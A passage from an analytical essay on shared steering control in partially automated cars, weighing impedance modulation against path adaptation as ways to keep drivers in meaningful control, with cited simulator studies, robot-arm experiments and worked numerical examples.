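The silent failures did create such disagreements, but the automation never adapted its stiffness or its path to the driver, so the experiment tested neither impedance modulation nor path adaptation. George and colleagues deliberately used simple versions of the two modes they compared, and their comparison may not hold for better ones. They describe their findings as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation, because their participants were few and similar to one another, a simulator carries no real danger, and a single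 question cannot capture something as complex as control or responsibility.

The driver was also always right about the danger, so the experiment included no case like Lucy's, in which the automation has detected something the driver has missed. George and colleagues recommend studying such cases next, for example when a car is hidden in the driver's blind spot. Ratings of felt control could be especially misleading in these cases. If Lucy's car swerved round a wreck she never saw, she might well report that she had lost control, although the car had done what she would have wanted.

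## Arguments for and against impedance modulation as meaningful control

The case for impedance modulation as a way of keeping drivers in meaningful control rests on four premises:

1. A driver controls the steering only if they have the power to determine the steering angle.
2. An automation that lowers its impedance gives the driver that power at once.
3. It does so even if the automation has misread where the driver wants to go.
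4. The driver feels the exchange of authority through the wheel and so knows who has control.

All four arguments concern automation that yields to the driver. Raising the automation's impedance takes power away from the driver, so it needs a separate defence, usually that the driver has missed a danger.

### Power over the steering angle

The claim that control requires power over the steering angle is too strong. Lucy, the driver in the fog, did not determine the angle when her car swerved round the wreck, yet the car served her wish to get home. Power over the angle is not sufficient for control either, since a driver who has lost track of the traffic may be unable to steer safely even with a light wheel. Both cases are consistent with a weaker claim, that drivers need the power to decide where the car goes if the law holds them responsible for where it goes. This claim applies to partial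 automation, where the driver is always responsible.

Lowering the impedance gives the driver more of this power, but how much more depends on how stiff the driver's arms are. In the emergency-steering experiment that Pan describes, the motor's stiffness was 5.96 newton-metres per radian at the low setting and 18.46 at the high one. If we leave out the tyres, the driver's share of control is K_H / (K_H + K_A). A driver with a stiffness of 8, near the lowest average that Tanaka and colleagues measured, gets 57% at the low setting and 30% at the high one. With a stiffness of 52, near the highest average, the shares are 90% and 74%.

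The exchange also takes time. Without a command, the stiffness in Izadi and Ghasemi's controller falls at a rate that would take it from 18.46 to 5.96 in 1.1 seconds. A car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 19 metres in that time. A controller could command a faster drop, but a driver who is pushing hard against a stiff motor may oversteer if the resistance suddenly disappears.

### When the automation has the wrong goal

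The best-supported premise is that yielding works even when the automation has misread the driver's goal. In the obstacle example, the driver aimed for +0.5 radians and the automation for −0.5, but the automation had only a tenth of the driver's stiffness, so the wheel reached +0.41. If the automation had aimed straight ahead, the wheel would have settled at +0.45. A large error about the driver's goal makes little difference because, at such low stiffness, the automation's target has little effect on the wheel.

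The automation still has to detect that the driver wants control. If it mistakes a determined driver for a relaxed one, it keeps its stiffness high, and its wrong goal keeps its full influence on the steering. Impedance modulation therefore requires the automation to interpret the driver's hold on the wheel instead of inferring the driver's goal.

One objection to impedance modulation is that the automation's aim does not change, so the driver has to keep working against it. In the obstacle example, a driver with a stiffness of 8 has to apply about 0.7 newton-metres for as long as the disagreement lasts, and the wheel turns back if the driver lets go. The reply is that many disagreements are brief. A driver who steers round a pothole wants the car to return to its line afterwards, so the unchanged aim is useful. But a driver who wants to stay on a different path has control only while they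 keep up the effort.

### Whether the driver feels the change

A driver who agrees with the automation feels no opposing torque, however stiff the motor is. The automation could therefore become ten times stiffer without the driver noticing until they next disagree, which may be during an emergency.

In the published debate *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), Joost de Winter argues that drivers can't tell by feel alone whether the system is on, because the forces on the wheel can be too weak to notice when they follow the automation's path closely or grip lightly. He notes that Volvo's Pilot Assist, which guides the steering by torque, also needs status lights.

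Forces that the driver does feel can also mislead. Smisek's (2017) dissertation, *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control*, studied remotely operated robots. The guidance forces combined with the forces from the robot's contact with objects, which could keep the operator from noticing errors in the guidance. Something similar might happen in a car, where the motor's torque combines with the pull of the tyres, but the dissertation's experiments did not involve driving.

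One remedy is to use a few distinct levels of authority instead of a continuous scale. Abbink and colleagues describe the "H-mode", inspired by horse riding. With loose reins, the automation holds its steering angle stiffly and has most of the authority. If the operator keeps up a firm input, the system changes to tight reins, in which the automation is softer and the operator has most of the authority. Two levels should be easier to learn than a continuous scale, and because the operator starts the change, it is less likely to surprise them.

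### What a firm grip means

Izadi's automation yields when the driver grips the wheel tightly. Smisek and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people grip harder when they stiffen their limbs, which supports using grip as a sign of impedance. Grip is a much less reliable sign of what the driver wants. Drivers may grip harder because they disagree with the guidance and want it to yield, or because the task has become more difficult, for example in a gust of wind, in which case they would benefit from more help.

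To compare the two responses, Smisek and colleagues asked eight people to keep a dot on a winding track by turning a handle. A firmer grip raised the stiffness of the guidance under one rule and lowered it under the other, within a range of 0.5 to 5 newton-metres per radian. Neither rule responded to grip forces below 1.75 newtons, so people could hold the handle comfortably. At times the motor pushed the handle off course, as a gust might, while the guidance stayed correct, and at other times the guidance followed the wrong track. The table shows how the average stiffness changed compared with undisturbed tracking.

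| Disturbance | Firm grip raises stiffness | Firm grip lowers stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside push, guidance correct | No significant change | Fell by 0.97 N·m/rad |
| Guidance follows the wrong track | No significant change | Fell by 2.02 N·m/rad |

When the guidance was wrong, yielding to a firm grip worked as intended, and people needed 4.8 newtons less steering force than with guidance that was always strong. But the same rule reduced the help during the outside push, when the person and the guidance had the same goal, because a controller that measures only grip cannot tell the two situations apart.

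Constant weak guidance also kept people closer to the track than either grip rule when the guidance was wrong. If guidance errors are the main concern, a permanently light setting may therefore be better than one that people have to squeeze to lighten. The participants also had advantages that drivers would lack. They knew which rule and which kind of disturbance to expect, and had practised with both for a minute.

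A firm grip may not reflect a decision. Arms stiffen just from opposing a steady torque, and Pan notes that drivers in emergencies tend to fight any steering intervention. If the automation yields to a startled driver, it responds to a reflex, whereas the tracking condition requires it to respond to the driver's reasons. The reflex may be right, but the automation can't detect that from the grip.

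Smisek replies that people have a view of how much authority they want during a task, and that the system should let them decide. This is a good argument for giving drivers a signal they can use on purpose, such as the sustained firm input of the H-mode, but it is less convincing for grip, which changes whether or not the driver intends it. Abbink and colleagues add that a driver-initiated change requires a sign that the driver is both willing and able to take more control. Grip might show willingness but not ability, because a driver who has just looked up from a phone can grip as hard as one who has been watching the road.

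### Relaxed drivers and weaker arms

Giving the automation more control when the driver's grip is loose raises the opposite problem, because it treats a loose grip as a sign of unfitness when a relaxed driver may be right. Suppose a driver with a loose grip sees an unlit cyclist that the sensors have missed, and begins to steer gently around them in good time. In the scheme that Izadi tested on 27 drivers, the loosest grip gives the automation's intended angle a weight of 99%, so the motor would resist this driver more than one who noticed the cyclist late and seized the wheel.

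The driver could tighten their grip to resist the guidance, and Smisek proposes a way of setting its strength that relies on this. The designer measures how far a relaxed arm gives way to a force and makes the guidance just strong enough to move the arm. A relaxed driver then follows the guidance but can overrule it by stiffening. This treats relaxing as consent, which is reasonable only if drivers know the rule and are paying attention.

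In Smisek's test, 12 people flew a simulated drone past obstacles. Guidance set for a relaxed arm and a weaker setting both reduced their workload compared with no guidance, but guidance that was too strong was worse than none. Smisek suggests that the weaker setting may suit driving, where the person should stay actively involved, and the relaxed-arm setting may suit collision avoidance. This supports a modest default stiffness, although results from a drone's control stick may not apply to a steering wheel.

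Drivers with weaker arms also have less control over the wheel. Izadi's system rescales grip force to each person's range, so a driver with weak hands can still reach the top band. But the wheel responds to the arms' actual stiffness. A driver with a stiffness of 52 has a 90% share against the motor's low setting of 5.96 in Pan's experiment. To give a driver with a stiffness of 8 the same share, the motor's stiffness would have to fall to about 0.9.

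It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Smisek found that people's arms responded similarly enough that tuning the guidance to each person might bring little benefit. The wide range that Tanaka and colleagues found partly reflects posture and effort rather than differences between people. However, neither study was designed to compare strong people with weak ones, and a system for public roads has to work for both.

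### The driver's mistakes and the automation's

High impedance protects against the driver's mistakes, and low impedance against the automation's. Pan reports the clearest test of this trade-off. Three groups of 16 people drove at 60 kilometres per hour, one with low impedance, one with high impedance and one with a disconnected wheel. From time to time a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered their lane and stopped about one second ahead, and the automation then steered left.

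The researchers had told participants that the automation would always help. In the last run it failed, either by steering into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle or by doing nothing when there was one. The table shows the number of collisions.

| Arrangement | Automation steers correctly (128 obstacles) | Automation steers wrongly (8 cases) | Automation does nothing (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
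| Low impedance | 29 | 3 | 2 |
| High impedance | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Wheel disconnected | 0 | 8 | 6 |

Participants with the stiff motor said they had recognised that the manoeuvre was wrong but found it difficult to override the automation in time. They had some authority over the steering but not enough ability to use it.

The differences in the last column were not statistically significant. The motor was off until the automation intervened, so when the automation did nothing, all three groups were steering an unassisted car. If the differences are real, they must come from what people had learned to expect. Participants whose wheel was disconnected during interventions said they had relied on the automation and reacted late or not at all. High authority could therefore make drivers less ready for a failure even when the motor isn't pushing against them.

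More stiffness does not always protect against driver mistakes. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the automation that took over suddenly had a motor gain 38% higher than the one that shared control throughout. Yet drivers hit far more of the obstacles they couldn't see with the sudden takeover, because many of them resisted it. Drivers who already feel the motor working may be less likely to fight it, so the point at which the automation gains control may matter as much as how stiff it becomes.

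De Winter uses Pan's results to argue that the driver should not share control in an emergency. If the automation steers correctly in 990 of 1,000 emergencies and wrongly in 10, then at the collision rates in the table there would be about 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected, 55 with high impedance and 228 with low impedance. He adds that disconnecting the wheel would still be best if the automation steered wrongly in a quarter of cases. It would be, but the totals are then 250, 254 and 264, and such small differences mean little with only eight wrong manoeuvres per group.

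The calculation also depends on which cases are counted. In Pan's experiment, the automation steered wrongly when there was no emergency. A car could do this at any time, while real emergencies are rare. If a car needed one emergency swerve in ten years and also made one false swerve, half of its interventions would be wrong. At the same collision rates, low impedance becomes safer than high once about 26% of interventions are wrong. The choice between them therefore depends on the ratio of false swerves to necessary ones, which a simulator experiment cannot establish.

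Pan suggests making the impedance high when the automation's confidence is high and reducing it when confidence is low. This would avoid using one setting for every situation. But it works only if the automation's confidence matches its accuracy. If the software classifies a shadow as a pedestrian with high confidence, it will steer wrongly with high impedance.

### Final authority and danger-based triggers

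Abbink and colleagues propose as a guideline that the human should always remain in control but be able to experience or initiate smooth shifts of authority. In their design, the automation gains authority by smoothly and temporarily stiffening the wheel when a driver does not respond adequately to a critical situation. Once the driver can no longer override the motor, however, they regard the system as an automatic controller. The guideline therefore allows the automation to resist the driver more strongly, provided the driver can still override it.

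A driver who resists by mistake can also override the automation. Several of the collisions in Pan's low-impedance group may have happened this way. Defenders of the guideline have to accept some of these crashes in order to let drivers correct the automation. That is easier to justify while drivers are legally responsible than it would be if the manufacturer were.

A designer who wants to protect the driver's final authority needs to limit torque as well as stiffness, because the motor's torque also grows with the size of the disagreement. At the high setting in Pan's experiment, a driver holding the wheel 0.51 radians (about 29 degrees) from the automation's angle has to resist 9.5 newton-metres of torque, which is roughly the effort that the UN override rule allows. A larger disagreement would require more effort than the rule allows unless the software capped the torque. Even with a cap,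 the driver needs enough time to overcome the motor.

Zwaan and colleagues made the wheel stiffen when the car neared the edge of the lane. With danger as the trigger, the automation doesn't have to interpret the driver's grip, but it does have to judge the danger correctly. Their wheel would also stiffen against a driver who was swerving around a cyclist.

Danger can also be a reason to soften the wheel, as in Della Penna and colleagues' design, which lets the driver choose which side of an obstacle to pass on. In their simulator experiment, which Abbink and colleagues summarise, drivers crashed less often, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than when they steered without help. This is some of the best evidence that changing impedance can improve safety without overruling the driver. However, the design protects drivers who react late only if the car detects the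 obstacle.

### The debate over shared and traded control

The dispute between de Winter and colleagues grew out of ten years of classroom debates. They begin with six pitfalls of automation: people may lose track of the situation or the system's mode, lose skill, have too little or too much to do, change their behaviour in ways that cancel the benefit, trust the system too much, or stop using it. David Abbink argues that these problems come from trading control and that haptic shared control is the remedy. De Winter defends traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground. They discuss shared control in general, but several of their arguments bear directly on impedance modulation.

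Abbink mainly argues that drivers who continuously feel the automation stay involved and learn its limits. He cites a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had handed over control drove off it. De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that the everyday benefits of sharing control are small. In one experiment by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with haptic guidance and 8.7 without it.

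Melman and colleagues also found that drivers went faster with the guidance, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106. De Winter takes this as evidence that shared control has pitfalls of its own. But in the same experiment, gradually weakening the guidance above a certain speed prevented the effect. Adjusting the automation's strength can therefore counter at least one of the six pitfalls, although here the adjustment depended on speed, not on the driver's grip.

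De Winter also argues that software will never predict drivers' intentions perfectly, so occasional conflicts are inevitable. He means this as an objection to sharing control at all, but it is also a reason to let shared-control automation yield to the driver, because yielding works when the prediction is wrong.

Petermeijer's criticism of Abbink is more damaging to impedance modulation. He finds it plausible that physical involvement keeps drivers engaged, but says there is little evidence for it. After long use, a driver might be "hands-on" but "mind-off". A grip sensor would not detect this inattention, so the automation could yield to someone who is no longer following the road. Abbink, Mulder and Boer had acknowledged in 2011 that the effects of long-term use on trust, reliance and skill were largely untested.

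On a test track, Petermeijer and others compared shared control with traded control, using the same automation to guide the car close past a parked one. Under shared control, drivers could correct the steering without switching the automation off, but they felt it push back, while under traded control they took over completely. Drivers preferred shared control, although Petermeijer expects that both could annoy people enough to make them stop using the systems.

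He proposes resolving this by trading control where the road is simple and the automation can give plenty of warning, and sharing it where the automation's limits are hard to predict. The authors present this as a hypothesis. Abbink also accepts traded control once manufacturers take responsibility for the automation's driving, but wants control shared while drivers are responsible. Both would use shared control where the automation is most likely to be wrong, which favours setting a low default impedance and requiring strong evidence before raising it.

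## Arguments for and against path adaptation as meaningful control

Path adaptation changes the automation's target path, whereas impedance modulation changes only how strongly it resists the driver. The argument for path adaptation starts from the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. A driver who pushes the wheel usually has a reason, and changing the target path responds to it more fully than lowering the resistance does. The change also lasts after the driver relaxes, so they don't have to keep pushing to get what they wanted.

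The weak point is that a driver's push on the wheel may not show the reason for it. A driver may push left to pass a cyclist, to see past a lorry or to change lanes, and the torque may be the same in all three cases. A defender can reply that the automation often doesn't need to identify the reason. If all three drivers want to be half a metre further left, moving the path by that much serves them all. But this holds only while they want the same position, which may be for two or three seconds.

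### Whose reasons count

People other than the driver also have reasons that matter. In the example of a zebra crossing, Mecacci and colleagues place pedestrians, drivers, car designers and the road authority on four levels, with pedestrians at the bottom and the road authority at the top. Under their rule, the traffic system should respond to the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of every group above it.

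Mecacci and colleagues give the example of a rule under which cars normally stop for a crossing pedestrian, even if the car has to override its driver. If a pedestrian blocks the crossing on purpose, the driver decides what to do and may honk or steer carefully round them. The example shows why a planner that adopted every path the driver pushed for could fail the tracking condition, for instance by planning a path between two pedestrians because the driver pushed towards the gap.

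The argument therefore needs a narrower premise, that the automation should respond to the driver's reasons when they are compatible with other people's. In a partially automated car, the driver must still be able to override the steering. The planner could reject a dangerous path, but the motor must leave the driver able to turn the wheel.

### The path and the objective behind it

The automation's aim lies only partly in its path. A planner chooses the path by weighting factors such as comfort, lane position and distance from obstacles. If the driver's push changes the path but not those weights, the planner may restore the old path the next time it searches.

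Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, designed a robot arm that changes the weights instead. When someone pushes the arm, the robot calculates how the push would bend its planned movement and treats the bent version as what the person wants. It then compares the two movements on features such as height above the table, and updates the weight of each feature:

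new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. One advantage of this learning is that a correction carries over, so if a person pushes the arm closer to one table, the arm will also move closer to the next.

In a car, the same rule could give a second cyclist more room because the driver had given more room to the first. But a push can change more than the driver intended. For example, a push to the left might raise the room beside a cyclist from 0.4 to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower the room beside the centre line from 0.6 to 0.4. With α at 0.5, the weight on the cyclist's room rises by 0.15 and the weight on the centre line falls by 0.10. The car will then leave cyclists more room but also drive closer to oncoming traffic, though the driver may have accepted being closer only for a moment.

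### Does changing the aim respond more fully?

Losey and colleagues compared their learning method with ordinary impedance control in an experiment with ten people. The robot carried a cup but had the wrong objective. In one task it let the cup tilt, in another it held the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Under impedance control, the arm gave way to a push and then returned to its original plan, whereas with learning it changed its objective and replanned the rest of the movement.

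The learning robot required significantly less force and less correction time. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| What people rated | Impedance control | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
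| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |

This is good evidence that people notice the difference between a machine that gives way and one that changes its aim. However, the conditions favoured learning because the robot was always wrong, the person was always right, and the researchers had shown participants the movement they were supposed to teach. The impedance was also constant, so the experiment did not test a controller that lowers its impedance when someone pushes.

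The closest evidence from driving supports the same conclusion. In the test car that Nakade and colleagues built, path adaptation reduced drivers' effort more than softening the wheel did. But less effort doesn't establish that the car was responding to the right reason.

### A push that becomes a plan

The new path remains after the driver relaxes, which is useful when they have changed lanes and want to stay there, but a disadvantage when they wanted only a brief detour. If the planner in Shoji and colleagues' demonstration had adopted the detour round the roadworks, the driver would have had to push again to return to the original path.

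An accidental pull on the wheel can have the same effect. Suppose a planner adds up the driver's torque over time and moves the path 0.25 metres for every newton-metre applied for one second. A driver who reaches for something on the back seat and pulls the wheel with 2 newton-metres for 1.5 seconds moves the path by 0.75 metres. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it then has only 10 centimetres left on that side. Automation that had only lowered its impedance would steer back once the pull stopped, but automation that had adapted its path would keep the car near the line until somebody corrected it.

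One reply is that the automation can wait before changing its plan. Nakade and colleagues' planner adapts the path only if the deviation is large enough and lasts long enough. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, a 2021 study of robot learning, proposes interpreting several corrections together rather than separately. In a car, a second push in the same direction would be some evidence that the first was deliberate.

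Waiting before adapting the path filters out short accidental pushes, but it doesn't distinguish a long detour from a lasting change of path. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car also travels about 17 metres for every second of waiting. In the meantime, the automation can lower its impedance so that the driver can still swerve at once. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* combines this kind of weaker assistance with a separate method for switching the lane that the system follows.

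Another reply is to ask the driver to confirm the change. Nakade and colleagues describe automated lane changes in existing cars that start only when the driver is holding the wheel, has switched on the indicator and has a safe gap in the traffic. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (Marcano, Tango and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system by Walch in which the driver approves or rejects an overtaking manoeuvre on a display. Confirmation makes the driver's intention much clearer than torque does and leaves a record of it. It suits a planned lane change but not an emergency swerve.

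Drivers have used both kinds of safeguard, but that does not show how well either prevents misreadings. Nakade and colleagues asked their five drivers to change lanes and did not compare different delays. They say that the time between the first push and the change of path needs careful adjustment for an acceptable steering feel.

### Reasons the planner doesn't have

A planner can misread even a long, deliberate push if its model leaves out what the driver cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away to keep it farther from her. The robot has no measure of distance from people, but it detects that the push moved the arm closer to the table, so it wrongly learns to stay close to it.

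The equivalent in a car might be a driver who moves left to avoid spray from a lorry. If the planner can explain steering left only as avoiding an obstacle or changing lanes, and it detects no obstacle, it may conclude that the driver wants to change lanes. Assigning a probability to each explanation doesn't solve this, because the probabilities indicate which explanation fits best, even when none fits well.

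Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, address the problem by also estimating how well the robot's explanations fit at all. In their model, the probability of a push is proportional to

e^(−β × cost)

where the cost measures how poorly the push serves a given objective, and β is the robot's confidence that its objectives can explain what the person is doing. At β = 0, a push reveals nothing about what the person wants.

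Suppose a planner assigns equal probability to a lane change and staying in lane, and the penalty for the driver's push is one unit lower if the driver intends to change lanes. If we leave out a normalising term, β = 1 makes the lane change 2.7 times as likely as staying, or 73%. At β = 0.1 the ratio is only 1.1, or 52%, which gives little basis for changing the planned path. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when a wrong explanation fits well. For example, a driver avoiding spray may steer exactly like one who is starting to change lanes.

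A simpler safeguard is to limit how much the system learns from each push. A second experiment by Losey and colleagues, with 12 people, compared a robot that updated every weight after a push with one that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. In the cyclist example, the second version would change the weight on room for the cyclist and keep the weight on the centre line the same.

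Updating one weight at a time led to significantly fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. When the robot had both the cup's angle and its height wrong, it also ended with a more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, the robot was better at keeping the cup's angle right but worse at learning the correct height. Force and interaction time did not differ significantly in either task.

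These tests used robot arms, and a participant who has taught a robot the wrong thing can push it again. A driver may have reached the oncoming lane before making a second correction. Nakade and colleagues and the LAMIH researchers designed their driver tests to show that path adaptation helps drivers who get the path they want, so those tests leave open how drivers notice and correct a path they never asked for.

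### Following a mistaken driver

An automation that plans its own path can catch a driver's mistakes. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with obstacles, a driver chooses an unsafe side 100 times, and the automation would detect the danger in 95 of those cases. An automation that keeps its own assessment can warn the driver or resist in those 95 cases, whereas one that adopts the driver's path without checking it helps the driver steer into danger.

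One reply is that the automation can adopt the driver's aim and still use its own sensors. The planner can search for the safest path on the driver's chosen side, switching sides only if it finds a safe one. In Zhang, Hu and Lv's design for highly automated cars, for example, the driver suggests a manoeuvre by gesture, and the automation remains responsible for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules.

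Marcano and colleagues tested a related check with 13 drivers in a simulator. The drivers followed a lorry travelling at 70 kilometres per hour, which blocked the automation's view of the road ahead, so the system suggested that the driver take over and overtake. If an oncoming vehicle then appeared too close, the motor steered back towards the original lane, applying more torque as the risk of collision rose. The researchers compared this with ordinary partial automation, which switched off when the driver applied more than 3 newton-metres of torque and gave no help during the manoeuvre.

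The system with the safety check did better on safety, usability and acceptance. This shows that drivers can accept an automation that opposes a dangerous choice, at least when an oncoming vehicle makes the reason obvious. But the automation never adopted the driver's path, so the experiment tested the safety check without path adaptation. The systems also differed in other ways, including how control passed between the driver and the automation.

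A check can also be wrong. If the sensors falsely detect a vehicle on the left, the planner will reject a swerve to that side. The driver can still complete the swerve if the motor gives way, but perhaps not if it stiffens as well. Limiting the planner therefore takes less control from the driver than limiting the wheel does, but it also protects less against the driver's mistakes.

Tests of path adaptation have mostly covered cases in which the driver is right, as in the simulator study for *A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving*. The predefined lane in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning for Haptic Shared Control Between Driver and Automation* prevents some bad paths, but a driver can still hit something without leaving the lane.

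### When both sides give way

Path adaptation can also fail because drivers adapt too. In the obstacle example, the driver aims for +0.5 radians and the automation for −0.5. If both respond to the conflict by switching to the other's target at the same moment, the driver aims for −0.5 and the automation for +0.5, so with equal stiffness the wheel stays at zero. If both give way again, they return to their original targets.

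They may also give way only partly. Let a be the share of the gap between the two aims that the driver closes in each round, and b the share that the automation closes. After each round, the gap is 1 − a − b times its previous size. If the two aims come together, they meet at

θ = (b·θ_H + a·θ_A) / (a + b)

using the aims they started with.

| Driver gives way by | Automation gives way by | What happens | Final aim (rad) |
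|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | They swap sides every round | None |
| 75% | 75% | They swap sides, but the gap halves each time | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | They agree after one round | 0 |
| 10% | 40% | The gap halves each time without a swap | +0.3 |
| 0% | 100% | The automation adopts the driver's side | +0.5 |

If the driver and the automation are equally willing to compromise, any path they agree on leads to the obstacle. The car passes safely only if one gives way much more than the other. Swapping also takes time. If each round takes half a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in four rounds.

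One solution is for the automation to change sides once and then keep to the new side until the car has passed the obstacle. Another is for it to adapt more slowly than the driver. Nakade and colleagues' system does this to some extent, because the wheel responds at the speed of the driver's torque while the planned path changes at the slower pace of the car's motion. The difference in speed makes it less likely that both will change at once, but a driver who gives up just before the automation adapts will still end up in a new conflict.

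However, if the driver changes sides because they have just seen a pedestrian, automation that is committed to its path and does not change again will oppose them. It would then need to lower its impedance while keeping its path.

The simulations of Izadi and Ghasemi's learning system could not reveal swapping because the simulated driver's preference stayed the same. A test in which drivers follow a prescribed route could not reveal it either. An experiment would have to let both the driver and the automation choose a side freely and change that choice.

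### Inferring a partner's goal through touch

People who are physically connected often avoid such standoffs because they can feel where the other person is heading. In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics* (Takagi, Usai and colleagues, 2018), 14 pairs followed a moving target on separate screens by turning their wrists. The partners could not see or talk to each other, but a simulated spring connected their wrists, with a stiffness of 0.3, 1.7 or 17.2 newton-metres per radian.

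The less accurate partner improved most with the stiffest spring. The more accurate partner did no worse with a stiff spring than with a soft one, but had to work harder than when tracking alone. Takagi and colleagues compared two models of how the partners interact. The one that better matched the real pairs has each person infer the other's goal from the force and combine it with what they see. In the other, each partner simply follows the other whenever the other is closer to the target. Both partners did worse in that simulation than they would have alone, unlike the real pairs.

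The inference was less precise through a soft spring. When eight other people tracked a target they could feel but not see, their errors grew as the spring became softer. *The role of haptic communication in dyadic collaborative object manipulation tasks* reports that participants in a 2022 experiment moved with less delay and better coordination when they could feel each other. The forces can be small, according to Sawers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2017) in *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals*.

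These results support path adaptation in one respect, since they show that touch can carry information about goals as well as effort. But the partners in Takagi and colleagues' study were following the same target, whereas in the obstacle example, combining the two goals would steer the car into the obstacle. Takagi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people in a competitive task, or one with several solutions, would still estimate their partner's goal but use the estimate differently.

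The effect of stiffness also creates a problem for systems that use both methods, because a change in the automation's intended angle is harder to feel when the automation has softened the wheel. Suppose the automation moves its intended angle by 0.1 radians while the driver holds the wheel still. With a stiffness of 5 newton-metres per radian, the torque changes by 0.5 newton-metres. If the automation has lowered the stiffness to 0.5, the torque changes by only 0.05 newton-metres, which a driver could easily miss.

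### Knowing what the automation now intends

Nakade and colleagues treat the fading of the opposing torque as a signal that the car has accepted the driver's intervention. The signal is easy to notice but ambiguous, because the torque also falls when the automation yields without adapting its path.

Losey and colleagues' participants had a similar difficulty. They felt the learning robot understood them but did not find it more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode" and do the task correctly. A driver who gets the right result without knowing what caused it has influence over the car, but is poorly prepared to use it in a new situation.

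This matters for the tracing condition as well as for comfort. Mecacci and colleagues argue that designers should ensure the system never responds to people who lack the knowledge and awareness that responsibility requires. On that view, a car should change its plan in response to a push only if the driver knows that pushing has this effect.

A display can give the driver information that steering torque doesn't convey. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a head-up display projects the driver's suggested manoeuvre onto the road ahead, so the driver can check how the car has interpreted the gesture. A car that responded to torque could show its new path in the same way, and the line would show whether the car had moved over temporarily or was changing lanes. Drivers in Marcano and colleagues' experiment used a display that showed the automation's state and when it needed help, but the experiment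 also changed the steering, so it doesn't isolate the display's effect. A display also takes time to read, and during a sudden swerve the driver should be looking at the road.

### Habits that form on both sides

If the automation learns from the driver over weeks or months, the driver is likely to learn from it too. In Ghys's experiment, even guidance along a fixed path changed how some drivers took curves. An adaptive path could change a driver's habits more gradually, and the automation would then use those habits as evidence of what the driver wanted.

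Suppose a car initially passes cyclists at 1.2 metres, while its driver prefers 1.5. If the car's passing distance moves a fifth of the way towards the driver's preference each week, and the driver's preference moves a fifth of the way towards the car's distance, both will converge on 1.35 metres. The driver will then feel no conflict, but cyclists will get less room than the driver originally wanted to give them, without anyone having decided that they should.

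This makes responsibility harder to trace. The driver pushed the wheel, the software interpreted the push, and the manufacturer chose the starting distance and the learning rule. *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* cites earlier research in which the blame for an accident fell on the driver rather than the automated system when the driver could have overridden it. If that pattern holds for adaptive cars, drivers could be blamed for a habit the car helped form.

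Responsibility can still be traced when influence is shared. A driving instructor shapes a learner's habits, for example, and people can still say who taught what. But a manufacturer can change the car's rule without the driver noticing, and the driver usually can't inspect what the car has learned.

Limiting what the car learns would help with this. A manufacturer could let the car learn how much room the driver likes to leave, within a range that an engineer has approved, but not which traffic rules to relax or which side of an obstacle to prefer. It could also store the original settings and a record of each lasting change, so that the driver could restore those settings and an investigator could compare them with the changes after a crash. Losey and colleagues' experiment with updating one weight at a time supports limiting what a machine learns from a single push, but it used a robot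 arm and lasted one session. A study would have to follow drivers for months to test whether such limits keep their habits their own.
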